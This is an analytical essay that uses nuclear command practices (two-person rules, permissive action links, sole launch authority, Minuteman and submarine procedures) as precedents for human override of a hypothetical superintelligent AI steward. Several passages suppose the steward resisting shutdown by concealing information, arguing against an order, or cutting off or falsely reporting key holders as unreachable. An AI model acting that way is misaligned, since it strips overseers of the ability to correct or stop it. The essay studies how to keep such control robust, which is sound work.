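# Nuclear two-person rules and permissive action links as precedents for AI override authority

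## What nuclear command and an AI override have in common

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures, devices and communication links that a state uses to decide whether to use its nuclear weapons and to carry out that decision. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each has had to decide who may give the order, who else must agree, what barriers remain between the order and the weapon's use, and what happens if the leaders are dead or out of reach. Two well-known parts of these systems are the two-person rule and the permissive action link (PAL). The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon or to carry out a critical step alone. A PAL is a lock in or on a weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code.

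Some proposals for a superintelligent steward raise similar questions. Such a steward is a hypothetical AI, far more capable than any human or institution, to which people entrust some part of governing. Humans would keep override authority, the recognised right to correct or dissolve the system whatever it prefers. A key holder is a person or body whose consent counts towards a launch order or an override. Nuclear specialists have spent decades working on how to give a few people reliable control over something very dangerous, and several of their distinctions apply to AI even where their hardware does not.

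### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, credit the political scientist Peter Feaver with the better-known name, the always/never dilemma. Measures that serve one aim can harm the other. According to Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, weapons that are ready to launch at a moment's notice, or that a machine can trigger automatically, are more likely to go off by mistake, while weapons disconnected from the command network and covered with safeguards are easier for an enemy to destroy or disable in a crisis.

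States have struck the balance differently, and individual states have changed it over time. A state that cares most about "always" may accept a greater risk of unauthorised use. In the extreme case, as Lewis and Tertrais point out, it may want a system that launches missiles after its political leaders have died.

Engineers can put figures on part of the "never" side. American design rules limit the chance of premature detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million in a serious accident, such as an aircraft crash. The "always" side is harder to measure because it depends on people and radio links as well as hardware.

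Specialists use "positive control" for the assurance that the forces will carry out a valid order, and "negative control" for the assurance that nothing happens without one. As an example of negative control, an American submarine crew needs a code from outside the boat before it can launch a ballistic missile.

For positive control there is a good example in a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. It requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and do everything needed to commit a weapon. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, noticed that planners collect this figure but leave it out of their formula for the chance that a warhead reaches its target. He illustrates the gap with invented numbers. If a missile is 90 per cent reliable and its crew has an 85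 per cent chance of receiving the order and acting on it, the combined probability is 0.90 × 0.85, or 0.765. The real overall figure, he concludes, is unknown. (American official documents also use "positive control" for keeping a weapon securely in custody, which really belongs to the other half of the pair. Hayes's sense is the one that matters for the comparison with AI.)

One piece of equipment can serve both kinds of control. In *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, Harvey (2019) mentions the two-way link to bombers, which lets commanders call the aircraft back before they strike.

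### Authority and ability

Authority is the legal or political right to act, and ability is the physical power to do so. The American president has the authority to order a nuclear strike but cannot personally fire a missile, while the officers in a launch centre can turn the keys but have no right to do so on their own initiative. Lewis and Tertrais use this distinction to correct a common misunderstanding about the two-person rule. The rule divides ability among several people, which makes it more likely that weapons will go off only on the right person's order. It need not divide authority, and in several countries one leader holds all the authority.

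Physical access to a nuclear weapon does not give someone the right to decide whether to use it. *NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein, 2019) treats this as a norm that took years to form, based on the view that using a nuclear weapon is a political decision as much as a military one. Much of nuclear command consists of preventing people who can use the weapons from doing so until those with the authority give the order. With an AI override, the worry is often the opposite, since a parliament could have the right to stop a steward but no means of doing so.

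### Safety and security

Safety devices guard against accidents, unlike security devices, which guard against adversaries. Modern American warheads contain switches called stronglinks, which block electrical energy from the parts needed for detonation unless they receive a particular signal. One stronglink needs a pattern of long and short pulses that a human must supply. Designers choose patterns that lightning and static electricity are extremely unlikely to produce. They also add weaklinks, components that fail early in a fire or crash and disable the weapon before the stronglink fails.

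All of this protects against accidents. An engineer can estimate how often lightning will imitate a pattern, but that estimate doesn't apply to someone who has learned the pattern and means to use it. Protecting against that person requires a security device such as a PAL, along with guards and vetted staff. Security measures often aim only to slow an intruder down, which is useful if responders are on the way. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Use Control* defines its subject as measures that allow timely authorised use while "precluding or delaying" an unauthorised detonation.

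Safety and security partly overlap. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) calls use control and safety "inseparable", because a lock that keeps out thieves must still satisfy the safety rules. But they need different tests. A shutdown switch passes a safety test if it works on a faulty AI. A security test has to check whether the switch would work on an AI that was trying to defeat it, or keep working after a hostile group had gained access to the controls. Success with ordinary faults is little evidence of either.

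### What an AI override would be

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes an arrangement precise enough to examine, under the name "bounded superintelligent authority". It has five conditions:

1. An AI whose abilities substantially exceed those of any human or human institution, across a broad range of matters relevant to governing, holds a defined role within several levels of government.
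2. A constitution limits its authority to a specified domain, such as checking compliance with treaties or monitoring risks to human survival.
3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything they have not explicitly handed up.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role, by means the constitution lays down.
5. The arrangement must come up for reauthorisation at regular intervals.

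Rost does not argue that such a steward is feasible or desirable. The description also assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job; if it is pursuing its own purposes, Rost considers the question of how to govern it moot. The override authority must also rest with identifiable human institutions, and using it must not require capabilities that those institutions lack. A rule that let a legislature dissolve the steward only after refuting its reasoning would fail the second requirement if no legislator could follow that reasoning.

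The four verbs in Rost's fourth condition reduce to two acts, correcting an AI and dissolving it. Correcting an AI means changing its goals, instructions or powers while it stays in service. Dissolving it means permanently ending its role, by shutting it down or removing all its powers. Constraining an AI is a form of correction, and so is suspending it, provided its role survives and its powers can be restored. Replacing an AI means dissolving it and appointing another. To correct an AI, the key holders must agree on what it should do instead, whereas to dissolve it they need only agree that it should stop. But dissolution takes away whatever people had come to rely on.

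Nuclear command has a near equivalent of dissolution. Some American weapons carry a command disablement system, which lets a person make the warhead useless by wrecking essential components without an explosion. Air Force doctrine, as Wellerstein quotes it, gives the president sole authority over both the execution and the "termination" of nuclear operations. Correction has no good nuclear equivalent, because a warhead has no goals to amend.

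Reauthorisation also differs from an override, which leaves the AI's authority in place until somebody acts to end it. Under a binding renewal requirement, that authority lapses unless somebody renews it. Rost compares this to ancient Rome, where a dictator received full powers in an emergency, but for six months at most.

Little has been written that directly compares nuclear command with an AI override. Rost finds no established literature on the override arrangement itself and tries out the analysis on six existing cases, including central banks, emergency powers and the European Commission, but none involving nuclear weapons. Writing on AI and nuclear weapons is usually about other questions. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, for example, worries about AI shaping the information leaders would use to make a launch decision. Most lessons for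 an override therefore have to be inferred from the nuclear record, which is weighted toward the United States. Wellerstein takes almost all his main examples from there, partly because no other nuclear power has released as much information.

### Four ways an override can fail

An override has its own version of the always/never dilemma. It should take effect whenever the key holders properly invoke it, and only then. In *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons*, Slocombe (2006), a former Pentagon under secretary for policy, lists four things that worry the designers of a nuclear command system: accidents, unauthorised use, the usurpation of legitimate power, and a proper order that nobody carries out. An override can fail in four roughly corresponding ways.

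| Override failure | What it would look like | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Not used when needed | The steward does harm while the key holders hesitate, disagree or fail to notice | Crews doubt that a valid order is authentic, or refuse it |
| Used when not needed | The key holders act on a false alarm, or misread a sound decision | A weapon detonates by accident |
| Seized by a faction | A minority gets hold of enough keys to redirect or shut down the steward | People without the right to use a weapon do so, or usurp the office that has it |
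| Formally held but powerless | The key holders give a valid order and nothing changes | Enemy action or a failed release code stops a valid order from getting through |

The match in the top row is loose because the two failures happen at different points. Slocombe's crews have already received an order. An override may well fail earlier because the key holders never reach a decision, perhaps for fear of losing the steward's services. Nuclear procedure is less help with this, since the absence of a launch order has been normal and desired every day since August 1945, whereas a steward already at work carries on if nobody gives an order.

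A needless override is only partly analogous to a nuclear accident. The "never" in the always/never rule forbids using a weapon without a valid order, but it does not cover a valid order that is a terrible mistake. Wellerstein thinks the familiar image of a mad president distracts from more ordinary dangers, such as poor judgement encouraged by bellicose advisers. A needless override would probably also be an error of judgement, made by authorized people following the correct procedure. A coded lock cannot prevent such an error, because it checks the code but not the reasons for using it. The damage also differs, because a detonation is irreversible, whereas key holders could lift a mistaken suspension the next day, though perhaps not reverse a mistaken dissolution.

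Seizure is the closest match of the four. In both settings, people without the right to act gain the ability to do so, or take over the office that carries the right. But they gain different powers. A stolen warhead lets its holders destroy things or threaten to. A faction that captured the power to correct a steward could keep the steward running and redirect it to serve the faction's ends, and outsiders might see no change for some time.

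The last failure is having authority without the ability to use it. Rost argues that a formal override mechanism is not enough without the practical capacity to exercise it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make a related distinction between control and oversight of an AI. They define control as operational measures that take effect before or during the system's deployment, while oversight either belongs to policy and governance or comes after the event. They argue that oversight can prevent harm only if some means of control supports it. Inspectors who could read every record of a steward's decisions but could not halt any of them would have oversight without control.

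The nuclear counterpart is decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the people entitled to give the order. Harvey says American planners in the Cold War worried most about a submarine close to the coast firing a low-flying cruise missile at Washington with little or no warning, followed immediately by an attack on the land-based missiles. "We never adequately solved this problem," he writes. The comparison is weakest here, because in Harvey's case an outside enemy cuts the link to inert weapons, whereas a steward might itself obstruct a valid order to stop, by concealing information or arguing against the order.

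## Who may order a nuclear strike, and whether anyone can veto it

In the United States, only the president may order a nuclear strike, and nobody else has to agree. Officers must carry out any legal order. Two-person rules cover many of the steps between the order and the launch, but not the order itself.

### From the president to the crews

Feaver distinguishes cases in which the military wakes up the president, because missiles seem to be on their way, from cases in which the president wakes up the military. American planners built the system mainly for an attack. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, reconstructs it from official documents and interviews with former officials. Once satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, officers bring more and more senior people into an emergency conference, and eventually the president. An order would then go through five steps:

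1. The president asks to discuss strike options, and the officer in charge of the Pentagon's command centre opens a formal decision conference. The head of Strategic Command would probably brief the president. Other advisers may join, but any of them could be out of reach, and the president is free to ignore them all.
2. The president picks a plan from the "black book", a menu of prepared strikes in the briefcase that a military aide carries everywhere. The president can also ask for something new. Planners can put together a small strike fairly quickly, with a hurried legal review, but not one that needs hundreds of weapons.
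3. A duty officer reads out a sequence of letters, and the president gives the matching response from a card with the nickname "biscuit". The card unlocks no weapon. It only shows that the caller is the president.
4. The command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which includes the plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles. Sending it could take as little as a minute.
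5. Crews compare the message with codes from their own safes, and fire. Land-based missiles could leave about two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about fifteen. Nobody can call either kind back.

The missiles' flight time limits how long a president has to decide whether to retaliate before an attack lands. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and choose.

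At the bottom of the chain of command, each land-based launch crew has two officers, and a submarine launch reportedly takes four people. These arrangements make it hard to fire without an order, but they do much less to help anyone stop a launch that has been ordered. Any two of a squadron's five crews can launch its missiles, so the six officers in the other three crews could all refuse without preventing the launch.

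Former defense secretary William Perry confirmed that the secretary mainly advises, and that a determined president could easily go around him. Many people used to believe that the secretary had to agree to a launch as well, but Wellerstein thinks Perry largely settled the point. The country's most senior officer has no veto either. In 2021 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command.

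The process would be slower if a president called the Pentagon unprompted. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once headed Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that with no incoming missile forcing a quick decision, the officers on duty would ask questions and bring in senior advisers. They would first tell the president that they needed more information, rather than refuse. If the order turned out to be illegal, they would have a duty to disobey it.

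The laws of armed conflict require that a strike be necessary, that it distinguish military targets from civilians, and that the harm to civilians be proportionate to the military purpose. These requirements can still permit a strike that kills millions of civilians. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that he would call a strike proportionate if it killed 7 million Russian civilians but saved 170 million American ones, provided that someone could show the lawyers it would have that effect. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a modified order more often than a refusal. Those doubts would have to arise near the top of the chain of command, because a crew in an underground bunker has almost no idea why an order was issued.

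A single order can also let others launch more weapons than the president intends. Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020), in *Right of Launch*, describe two kinds of unlock code. A selective code lets crews fire particular missiles at particular targets, while a universal code releases all of them. A president about to board a helicopter in the middle of a nuclear exchange has good reason to send the universal code in case communications fail. From then on, Strategic Command, the Pentagon's command centre and even an isolated submarine crew could launch more weapons without going back to the president, although the authority to order a launch would still belong to the president alone. If the president then decided to stop, technicians would need about a day to change the codes at a missile base, and submarines might take days or weeks just to reach port.

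### How one person came to decide

The order to bomb Hiroshima was a directive of July 25, 1945, sent to the air force commander in the Pacific with the approval of the secretary of war and the army chief of staff. It listed four possible target cities and ordered him to drop further bombs on them as soon as they were ready, so the attack on Nagasaki needed no new decision. President Truman did not give the order, but he knew the general plan and let it go ahead. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described the president's part as "one of noninterference".

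On August 10, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported in a memo that another bomb would be ready in about a week. The army chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote on it by hand that the bomb was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President". Japan had just offered to surrender, and Truman told his cabinet that he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people. Presidential control of nuclear weapons therefore began with an order to stop bombing that would otherwise have continued by default, and any further strike now required the president's approval.

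For the next few years Truman kept control of the bombs by not giving them to the military. The weapons had no locks, so anyone who had one could set it off. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of the stockpile to a civilian commission. When the defense secretary pressed for military custody in 1948, Truman answered that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

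In September 1948 the National Security Council adopted the conclusions of a paper, NSC-30, which leaves the decision on using atomic weapons in war to the Chief Executive, "when he considers such decision to be required". The paper settles surprisingly little else for one that lasted so long. It recommends against deciding whether the United States would use the weapons at all, or in what circumstances, partly because the Soviet Union might take any public hesitation as a sign of weakness.

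Sources disagree on whether the president's power has a firmer basis than this. The Congressional Research Service treats it as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Wellerstein is unconvinced, pointing out that the 1946 act covers the transfer of weapons to the military, not their use, and that the Constitution divides the war powers between the president and Congress. He thinks people found the legal arguments later to justify an existing practice, and the order of events supports him. President Kennedy seems to have held a similar view. He remarked in 1962 that there was no logical reason why the president should have the decision, and added, "History had given him this power."

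The reason for the rule has changed too. Truman wanted to restrain his generals, but Knight-Boyle finds that today's defenders of the rule mostly argue that one person deciding alone can respond quickly.

### What other nuclear states do

Governments keep most of their rules for ordering a nuclear strike secret, and outsiders often disagree about the same country. The table starts from Wellerstein's 2019 survey and adds later developments.

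| State | Who reportedly gives the order | Second person | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | None | What officers would do with a doubtful order |
| Britain | Prime minister | None | How far ministers would share in the decision |
| France | President | A senior military aide holds half the codes | Whether the aide could also start an order |
| Russia | President, defence minister and chief of the general staff | Two of the three must act | Whether the president must be one of them |
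| China | Heads of two committees | None in practice, since one man heads both | Whether other members have a say |
| Israel | Prime minister | Defence minister, or another minister | How firm the reports are |
| India | Prime minister, as head of a political council | None known | Whether the prime minister can act alone |
| Pakistan | Prime minister, as head of the National Command Authority | None known | What the 2025 reform changed |
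| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | None known | The procedure |

France's divided code shows why it helps to distinguish authority from ability. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* lists France, like the United States, as a country where the president alone can order a strike. That is consistent with Wellerstein's account if the aide's half of the code is meant only to confirm the order and gives him no right to judge it. An aide who withheld his half would still have a veto in practice.

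The Russian system looks like a k-of-n threshold, in which any k of n key holders can act. The president, the minister and the general each have a communication case for authorising a strike, so the threshold would be two out of three. If the president must always be one of the two, the other men can only confirm or block his order, but if any two are enough, the minister and the general could start a nuclear war without him. The president also appoints both of them, which may be partly why Lewis and Tertrais class Russia with France as the closest models to the United States, even though Russian designers seem to have wanted to stop one person from acting alone.

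Wellerstein reports that a nuclear launch in China is believed to require the heads of two committees, but the same man heads both, so no second person has to consent. He argues that a system that uses separate roles as a check should not let one person hold both. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), China's "Chairman Responsibility System" gives launch authority solely to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party. A Chinese military text from 2004 had left room for the whole commission to decide.

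Israeli prime ministers have often served as their own defence ministers. When that happens, another minister reportedly takes the second role in authorising a strike, so the decision still requires two people.

Britain insists that the armed forces have no discretion once the prime minister has given the order, which rules out a military veto in principle. In India, the prime minister holds launch authority. The same has been true in Pakistan since 2010, when the authority passed from the president. In November 2025 a constitutional amendment reorganised Pakistan's high command. It created a chief of defence forces, a post that goes to the army chief, and a commander of the National Strategic Command, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation. It is not publicly clear how this affects the launch decision. The amendment strengthens the army's control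 over the personnel responsible for the weapons, whereas Wellerstein describes nuclear states as usually moving from loose military control towards central civilian control.

He could find nothing authoritative on North Korea in 2019. A law the country passed in September 2022 gives Kim all decisive powers over nuclear weapons.

### The case for a single decider

Wellerstein considers four arguments for leaving the decision to one person and takes the one about speed most seriously. A state whose weapons might not survive an attack may have only minutes to use them, and he thinks this matters even more for countries such as India and Pakistan than for the United States. He replies that the American version of the argument assumes the president must retaliate before the enemy's missiles land. Perry and the former launch officer Bruce Blair both argued that the United States could absorb a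 first strike and retaliate later, because enough of its forces would survive. Even if they are wrong, the argument covers only retaliation, since a president who is considering using nuclear weapons first usually faces no incoming missiles.

Requiring a group decision might also weaken deterrence. An enemy might believe that it could paralyse the group by killing one member, or that the group would never make up its mind. Wellerstein accepts this concern but notes that nuclear states already tolerate codes, locks and two-person rules that raise the same doubts. A group rule could revert to a single decider under conditions set in advance, so killing one member would gain the enemy nothing. Lewis and Tertrais looked for signs that adversaries take states with collective decisions less seriously, and found none.

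The argument from decisiveness is vaguer. It holds that only one person can make so grave a decision, much as a ship needs one captain. Wellerstein traces the idea to Plato, who used the ship analogy to argue for dictatorship, and observes that states have found many other ways to govern themselves. He would rather ask social scientists how groups of different sizes make decisions.

Wellerstein accepts the last argument, that civilians should control the weapons, but doesn't see why this requires only one civilian. Presidents did restrain their generals several times in the early Cold War. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found in its research for *A Sobering Duty* that presidents were mostly horrified when they saw the plans for nuclear war. But people now tend to worry about a reckless president and trust the generals to stop him. This reverses Truman's arrangement and, as Wellerstein points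 out, damages the civilian control that giving the president sole authority was supposed to protect.

His replies are convincing for first use. They are weaker for retaliation under attack, because they depend on whether a country's forces can survive long enough for several people to confer. The United States has submarines at sea that could survive that long, but smaller nuclear powers may not have such forces.

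### Proposals for a second consent

Most American reformers accept this division and do not try to change the rules for retaliation. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher likewise thinks limits on a first strike are possible but changes to retaliation are unlikely.

In 1975 Jeremy Stone, then president of the Federation of American Scientists, proposed that the US president should need approval from a majority of a special committee of Congress before using nuclear weapons first. The committee would consist of party leaders from both houses and the senior members of several committees. Wellerstein calls this unwieldy, and fears that merely asking for the committee's consent could set off an international crisis. Arthur Miller and Bart Cox objected in the 1980s that Congress has often been quite willing to let presidents wage war, and that some of its members are more warlike than the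 president. Giving a second party a veto therefore slows a decision to strike only if that party is at least as cautious as the president.

A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would forbid a nuclear first strike unless the full Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. In a letter to President Biden that the Office of Senator Markey published, they recall introducing it during the Obama administration, to show that they objected to the policy rather than to one party's president. They reintroduced it in January 2025. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025) lists six co-sponsors, and Dumbacher considers such bills unlikely to advance. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. Wellerstein doubts that any supporter expects Congress ever to approve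 a first strike, which would make the bill a no-first-use policy in effect. Knight-Boyle sees a constitutional problem if the country is already at war, because the bill would then restrict the commander in chief's use of forces during the fighting.

Other proposals require certification instead of a vote. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the defense secretary certify that an order is valid, meaning that it came from the president, and the attorney general certify that it is legal. They would waive both requirements under enemy attack. Representative Scott Peters introduced a narrower bill in May 2025 that would give both tasks to the defense secretary, with an exception for launching on warning of an attack. In *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, Peters acknowledges that some critics will say the bill restricts the president too much and others will say the exception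 weakens it too much, and he thinks both have a point.

Certificates have two drawbacks. To know whether the requirement applies, someone must first decide whether the country is under attack, which could be the very question in dispute. Knight-Boyle also objects to giving unelected officials an effective veto over an elected president. Wellerstein adds that legality may be the wrong test. American lawyers have found very large nuclear war plans compatible with the laws of war, so an order could be legal and still be a terrible decision.

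Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter would require the president to get consent from the first two officials in the line of succession, usually the vice president and the House Speaker. If they could not be reached within a reasonable time in a crisis, the president could decide alone. The proposal meets several objections, because both officials hold elected office, two people can confer quickly, and an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing one of them. The "reasonable time" standard is its weak point, because a president who wanted to act alone would have an incentive to declare the others unavailable. The rule would need to specify who verifies that they cannot be reached.

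Wellerstein suspects that small groups work better but are more prone to groupthink, while members of large groups may leave the responsibility to one another. He also doubts that limits on first use would prevent every bad decision. Under such limits, if terrorists set off a nuclear device in an American city, or a small state fired a single missile that failed in flight, a president might still be free to retaliate on any scale without asking anyone.

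Weaker measures would only slow the president down. Lewis and Tertrais would require him, when time allows, to hear from the vice president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, none of whom could block the order. A more recent House bill, H.R. 8902, would require the defense secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war. Neither measure would stop a determined president, but they might help with the more common danger of a president who has heard only one side.

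### Vetoes that depend on disobedience

Many defenders of the present system think it already has a veto, because somebody would refuse an insane order. Two episodes from the 1970s suggest how such a refusal might work.

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and eventually discharged him. It argued that if every launch officer had to be satisfied about the president's state of mind, no enemy could be sure that the missiles would be launched, and that a crew knows far too little to judge. Wellerstein thinks most people would agree that the launch officer should not make this decision, but he asks who should, since the Air Force's response did not settle whether anyone above Hering should make it.

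In the other episode, during President Nixon's last days in office in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger is supposed to have told military commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order from the president. The story is contested. It rests largely on later accounts, and no written instruction has become public. Even if it is true, Schlesinger had no power to insert himself into the chain of command, and Knight-Boyle concludes that officers would have had no obligation to follow his instruction. An officer who received a launch order would have had to choose whether to disobey the president or Schlesinger. Nixon never gave such an order, so nobody knows what the officer would have done.

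Around the end of President Trump's first term, Milley similarly told officers in the nuclear chain to call him if a launch order came, although by his own account he was not in the chain of command. He could have delayed an order only if the officers chose to wait for him.

Under military law, service members must refuse illegal orders, but refusing a legal one can bring five years in prison, or the death penalty in wartime. Betts and Waxman conclude that a safeguard is unreliable if it depends on people disobeying orders without clear legal backing. Wellerstein argues that people who find it comforting that someone could informally veto the president's order should be willing to write that power down and say who holds it. He thinks leaving the veto to improvisation is perhaps the worst option because, in all but the most obviously crazy cases, it adds uncertainty to a crisis.

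### What this means for an AI override

People who write a rule for correcting or dissolving a steward will probably start by naming offices, such as the head of a regulator and the president of a court. But one person can come to hold both posts, as with China's two committees, and then supply both required signatures. Israel's reported practice is a better model, because it brings in a substitute when one person holds both posts. Russia's case suggests going further, since a key holder may be a weak check on another who can dismiss him. An override rule should require different people and limit how far any of them depends on the others for a job.

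The informal veto would reappear among the technicians who carry out an override. Suppose a legislature orders them to shut down a steward that manages the electricity supply, and they think the order is a mistake. Some would comply and others would stall. Stalling would be welcome if the order came from a faction with no right to give it, but nobody could count on the technicians to stall. It would be safer to name one person who may pause an order, state the permitted grounds, and set a time after which the order takes effect unless a second body cancels it. Then a technician would not have to risk his career, as Hering did, to raise a reasonable question.

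Any group rule also needs a provision for when the group cannot meet. Gronlund, Wright and Fetter let one person decide in that case, which is sensible if the main fear is that an enemy will try to prevent retaliation. With a steward, the harder question is who decides that the key holders are unreachable. If the steward runs the communications network, it could cut them off or falsely report them missing. The evidence that triggers the fallback would have to come through a channel that the steward does not control.

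## The two-person rule

The president can decide alone to use nuclear weapons, but almost no one below the president may handle one alone. The two-person rule applies to mechanics, guards and couriers as well as launch crews, and it mostly covers routine work, when no one expects a launch order.

### What counts as two people

The current American version of the rule, in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020, amended 2022), requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or a critical component, such as a device that holds launch codes. Both must have passed a reliability screening, and both must know the task and its safety and security rules well enough to notice promptly if the other does something wrong or unauthorised.

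The Air Force sets up "no-lone zones", which no one may enter alone, around weapons and critical components. It posts the signs inside the entrance, never outside, presumably to avoid guiding an intruder. The guard at the door cannot count as a partner for someone inside. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, and a visitor without certification needs two escorts.

A breach counts as a violation only if somebody had the opportunity to tamper, which the Air Force defines as enough time and physical proximity to do it. For example, one member of a larger group may use a lavatory inside the zone if they can't reach the weapon from there. A real emergency that threatens people or the weapon's security also justifies departing from the rule, but a war exercise does not.

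The Air Force divides its most sensitive information so that even a complete two-person team never has all of it, a practice called "split knowledge". "Split handling" does the same for the components needed for a launch. People who know too much may not join a team with access to a weapon, including anyone cleared for Sigma 14, a category of secrets about ways to defeat a weapon's protection against deliberate unauthorised detonation.

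### Launching a Minuteman missile

The Minuteman III is the American land-based nuclear missile. Five two-officer crews control a squadron's fifty missiles from underground launch centres miles apart. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) let one officer in a crew sleep. Both must be awake if the container of authentication codes is unlocked with the codes inside, a seal on the equipment looks doubtful, the blast door is not secured, or anyone else is in the room. The last condition does not apply to visits by a few senior commanders, unless the commander has read the Air Force's studies of how an unauthorised launch might happen.

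If a launch order arrived, the crew would go through these steps:

1. Both officers check that the order is authentic. Neither may begin any launch command until both have done so.
2. They enter the unlock codes that came with the order and send an "enable" command, which prepares the missiles to accept a launch command.
3. They turn their keys together. As The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains, the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both within the short time allowed.
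4. The missiles register this as one vote. When a second launch centre votes as well, they launch.

If no second vote comes, the first one still counts, but it starts a timer. The Air Force sets this to at least 30 minutes so that other crews have time to notice the command and inhibit it. A crew that sees an unauthorised launch command must start inhibiting it immediately. After an attack that destroyed four of the five centres, the timer would let the surviving crew retaliate on its own. In peacetime, it gives any one of the other four crews time to stop two officers acting without orders. Two rogue crews acting together would face no delay, although they would still need the unlock codes.

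This only works if another launch centre is watching, so at least two centres must be able to monitor and inhibit every missile in the squadron. If one centre could launch a missile and no other could stop it, maintenance crews must go to the missile and lock it in a safe position by hand.

If only one centre can still monitor and inhibit, the Air Force can instead keep it operating with a launch panel that holds only the inhibit code. In peacetime, a crew without an outside check can therefore stop a launch but not start one. At high states of alert, the Air Force can put the launch codes back and station two crews in the remaining centre, both of which must authenticate an order before either begins to carry it out. This restores the number of people but not their separation, because all four officers are in one bunker, hear the same reports, and can persuade one another.

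An aircraft can also launch the missiles if the ground centres cannot. The ground crews keep it locked out by resetting a timer, which they must not let run out without authority. If all the crews were dead, the timer would run out and the aircraft would no longer be locked out.

### Submarines

A submarine has no neighbouring crews to inhibit its launch, so the checks have to be on board. According to published accounts of the American procedure, officers together authenticate the launch message, which contains the combination to a safe holding a key needed for firing. The captain uses that key to give permission to fire, and the weapons officer, in a different part of the boat, pulls the trigger. Many other sailors are needed to bring the boat to the right depth and prepare the missiles. Lewis and Tertrais mention reports that captains are expected to contact the outside if an order seems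 out of place. At least one captain has said he would insist on confirmation and a reason if an order came in peacetime.

The best-known example of a three-person rule comes from the Soviet submarine B-59, which was near Cuba in October 1962 with a nuclear torpedo on board. American destroyers were dropping small explosive charges to make it surface. In the popular version, the captain and the political officer wanted to fire, the rules required a third officer's consent, and Vasily Arkhipov refused. Arkhipov was the chief of staff of the submarine brigade and happened to be on board.

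The evidence for a formal three-way vote is thin. The story depends heavily on the later recollections of Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, who said the captain lost his temper, then calmed down and decided to surface after talking to the other two men. If Orlov is right, Arkhipov's presence may have mattered a great deal, but as a colleague whose opinion the captain respected rather than as someone with a formal vote. On another boat in the group, the captain would have had one fewer senior officer to talk to.

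Other states use forms of the rule that depend less on people in the same room. Lewis and Tertrais describe systems in which an official who verifies each step reports upward through a separate chain, and others in which separate orders for launchers and warheads go through different chains of command. Someone who corrupted one chain would still have to corrupt the other, whereas the officers in a two-person crew share a commander and are often friends.

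### Choosing the people

The United States also screens the people it pairs. Its Personnel Reliability Program dates from the early 1960s. Commanders certify each person after a security investigation, a review of medical and personnel records, and an interview, and can later suspend or remove them. All candidates take drug tests, and according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), those chosen for certain command and control posts also face random polygraph examinations.

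The latest yearly figures available for removals are old. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, collected them from Pentagon reports for 1975 to 1990:

| Year | People in the programme | Removed during the year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

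Drug abuse was the largest cause over the whole period, at 30 per cent. Undesirable mental, physical or character traits accounted for another 20 per cent, and courts martial and similar trouble for 16 per cent. Abrams attributes most of the decline to drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy that began in 1981. He found no evidence that supervisors had become lax.

He also concludes that there were at least 1,900 unstable people in the nuclear forces at any one time, but the figures don't show this. The 1,900 were removed over a year, and some had only a poor attitude or had neglected their duties. The number who should have been removed but weren't is unknown, and could be larger or smaller than 1,900. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) still includes a template for an annual status report, so the Pentagon probably has more recent totals.

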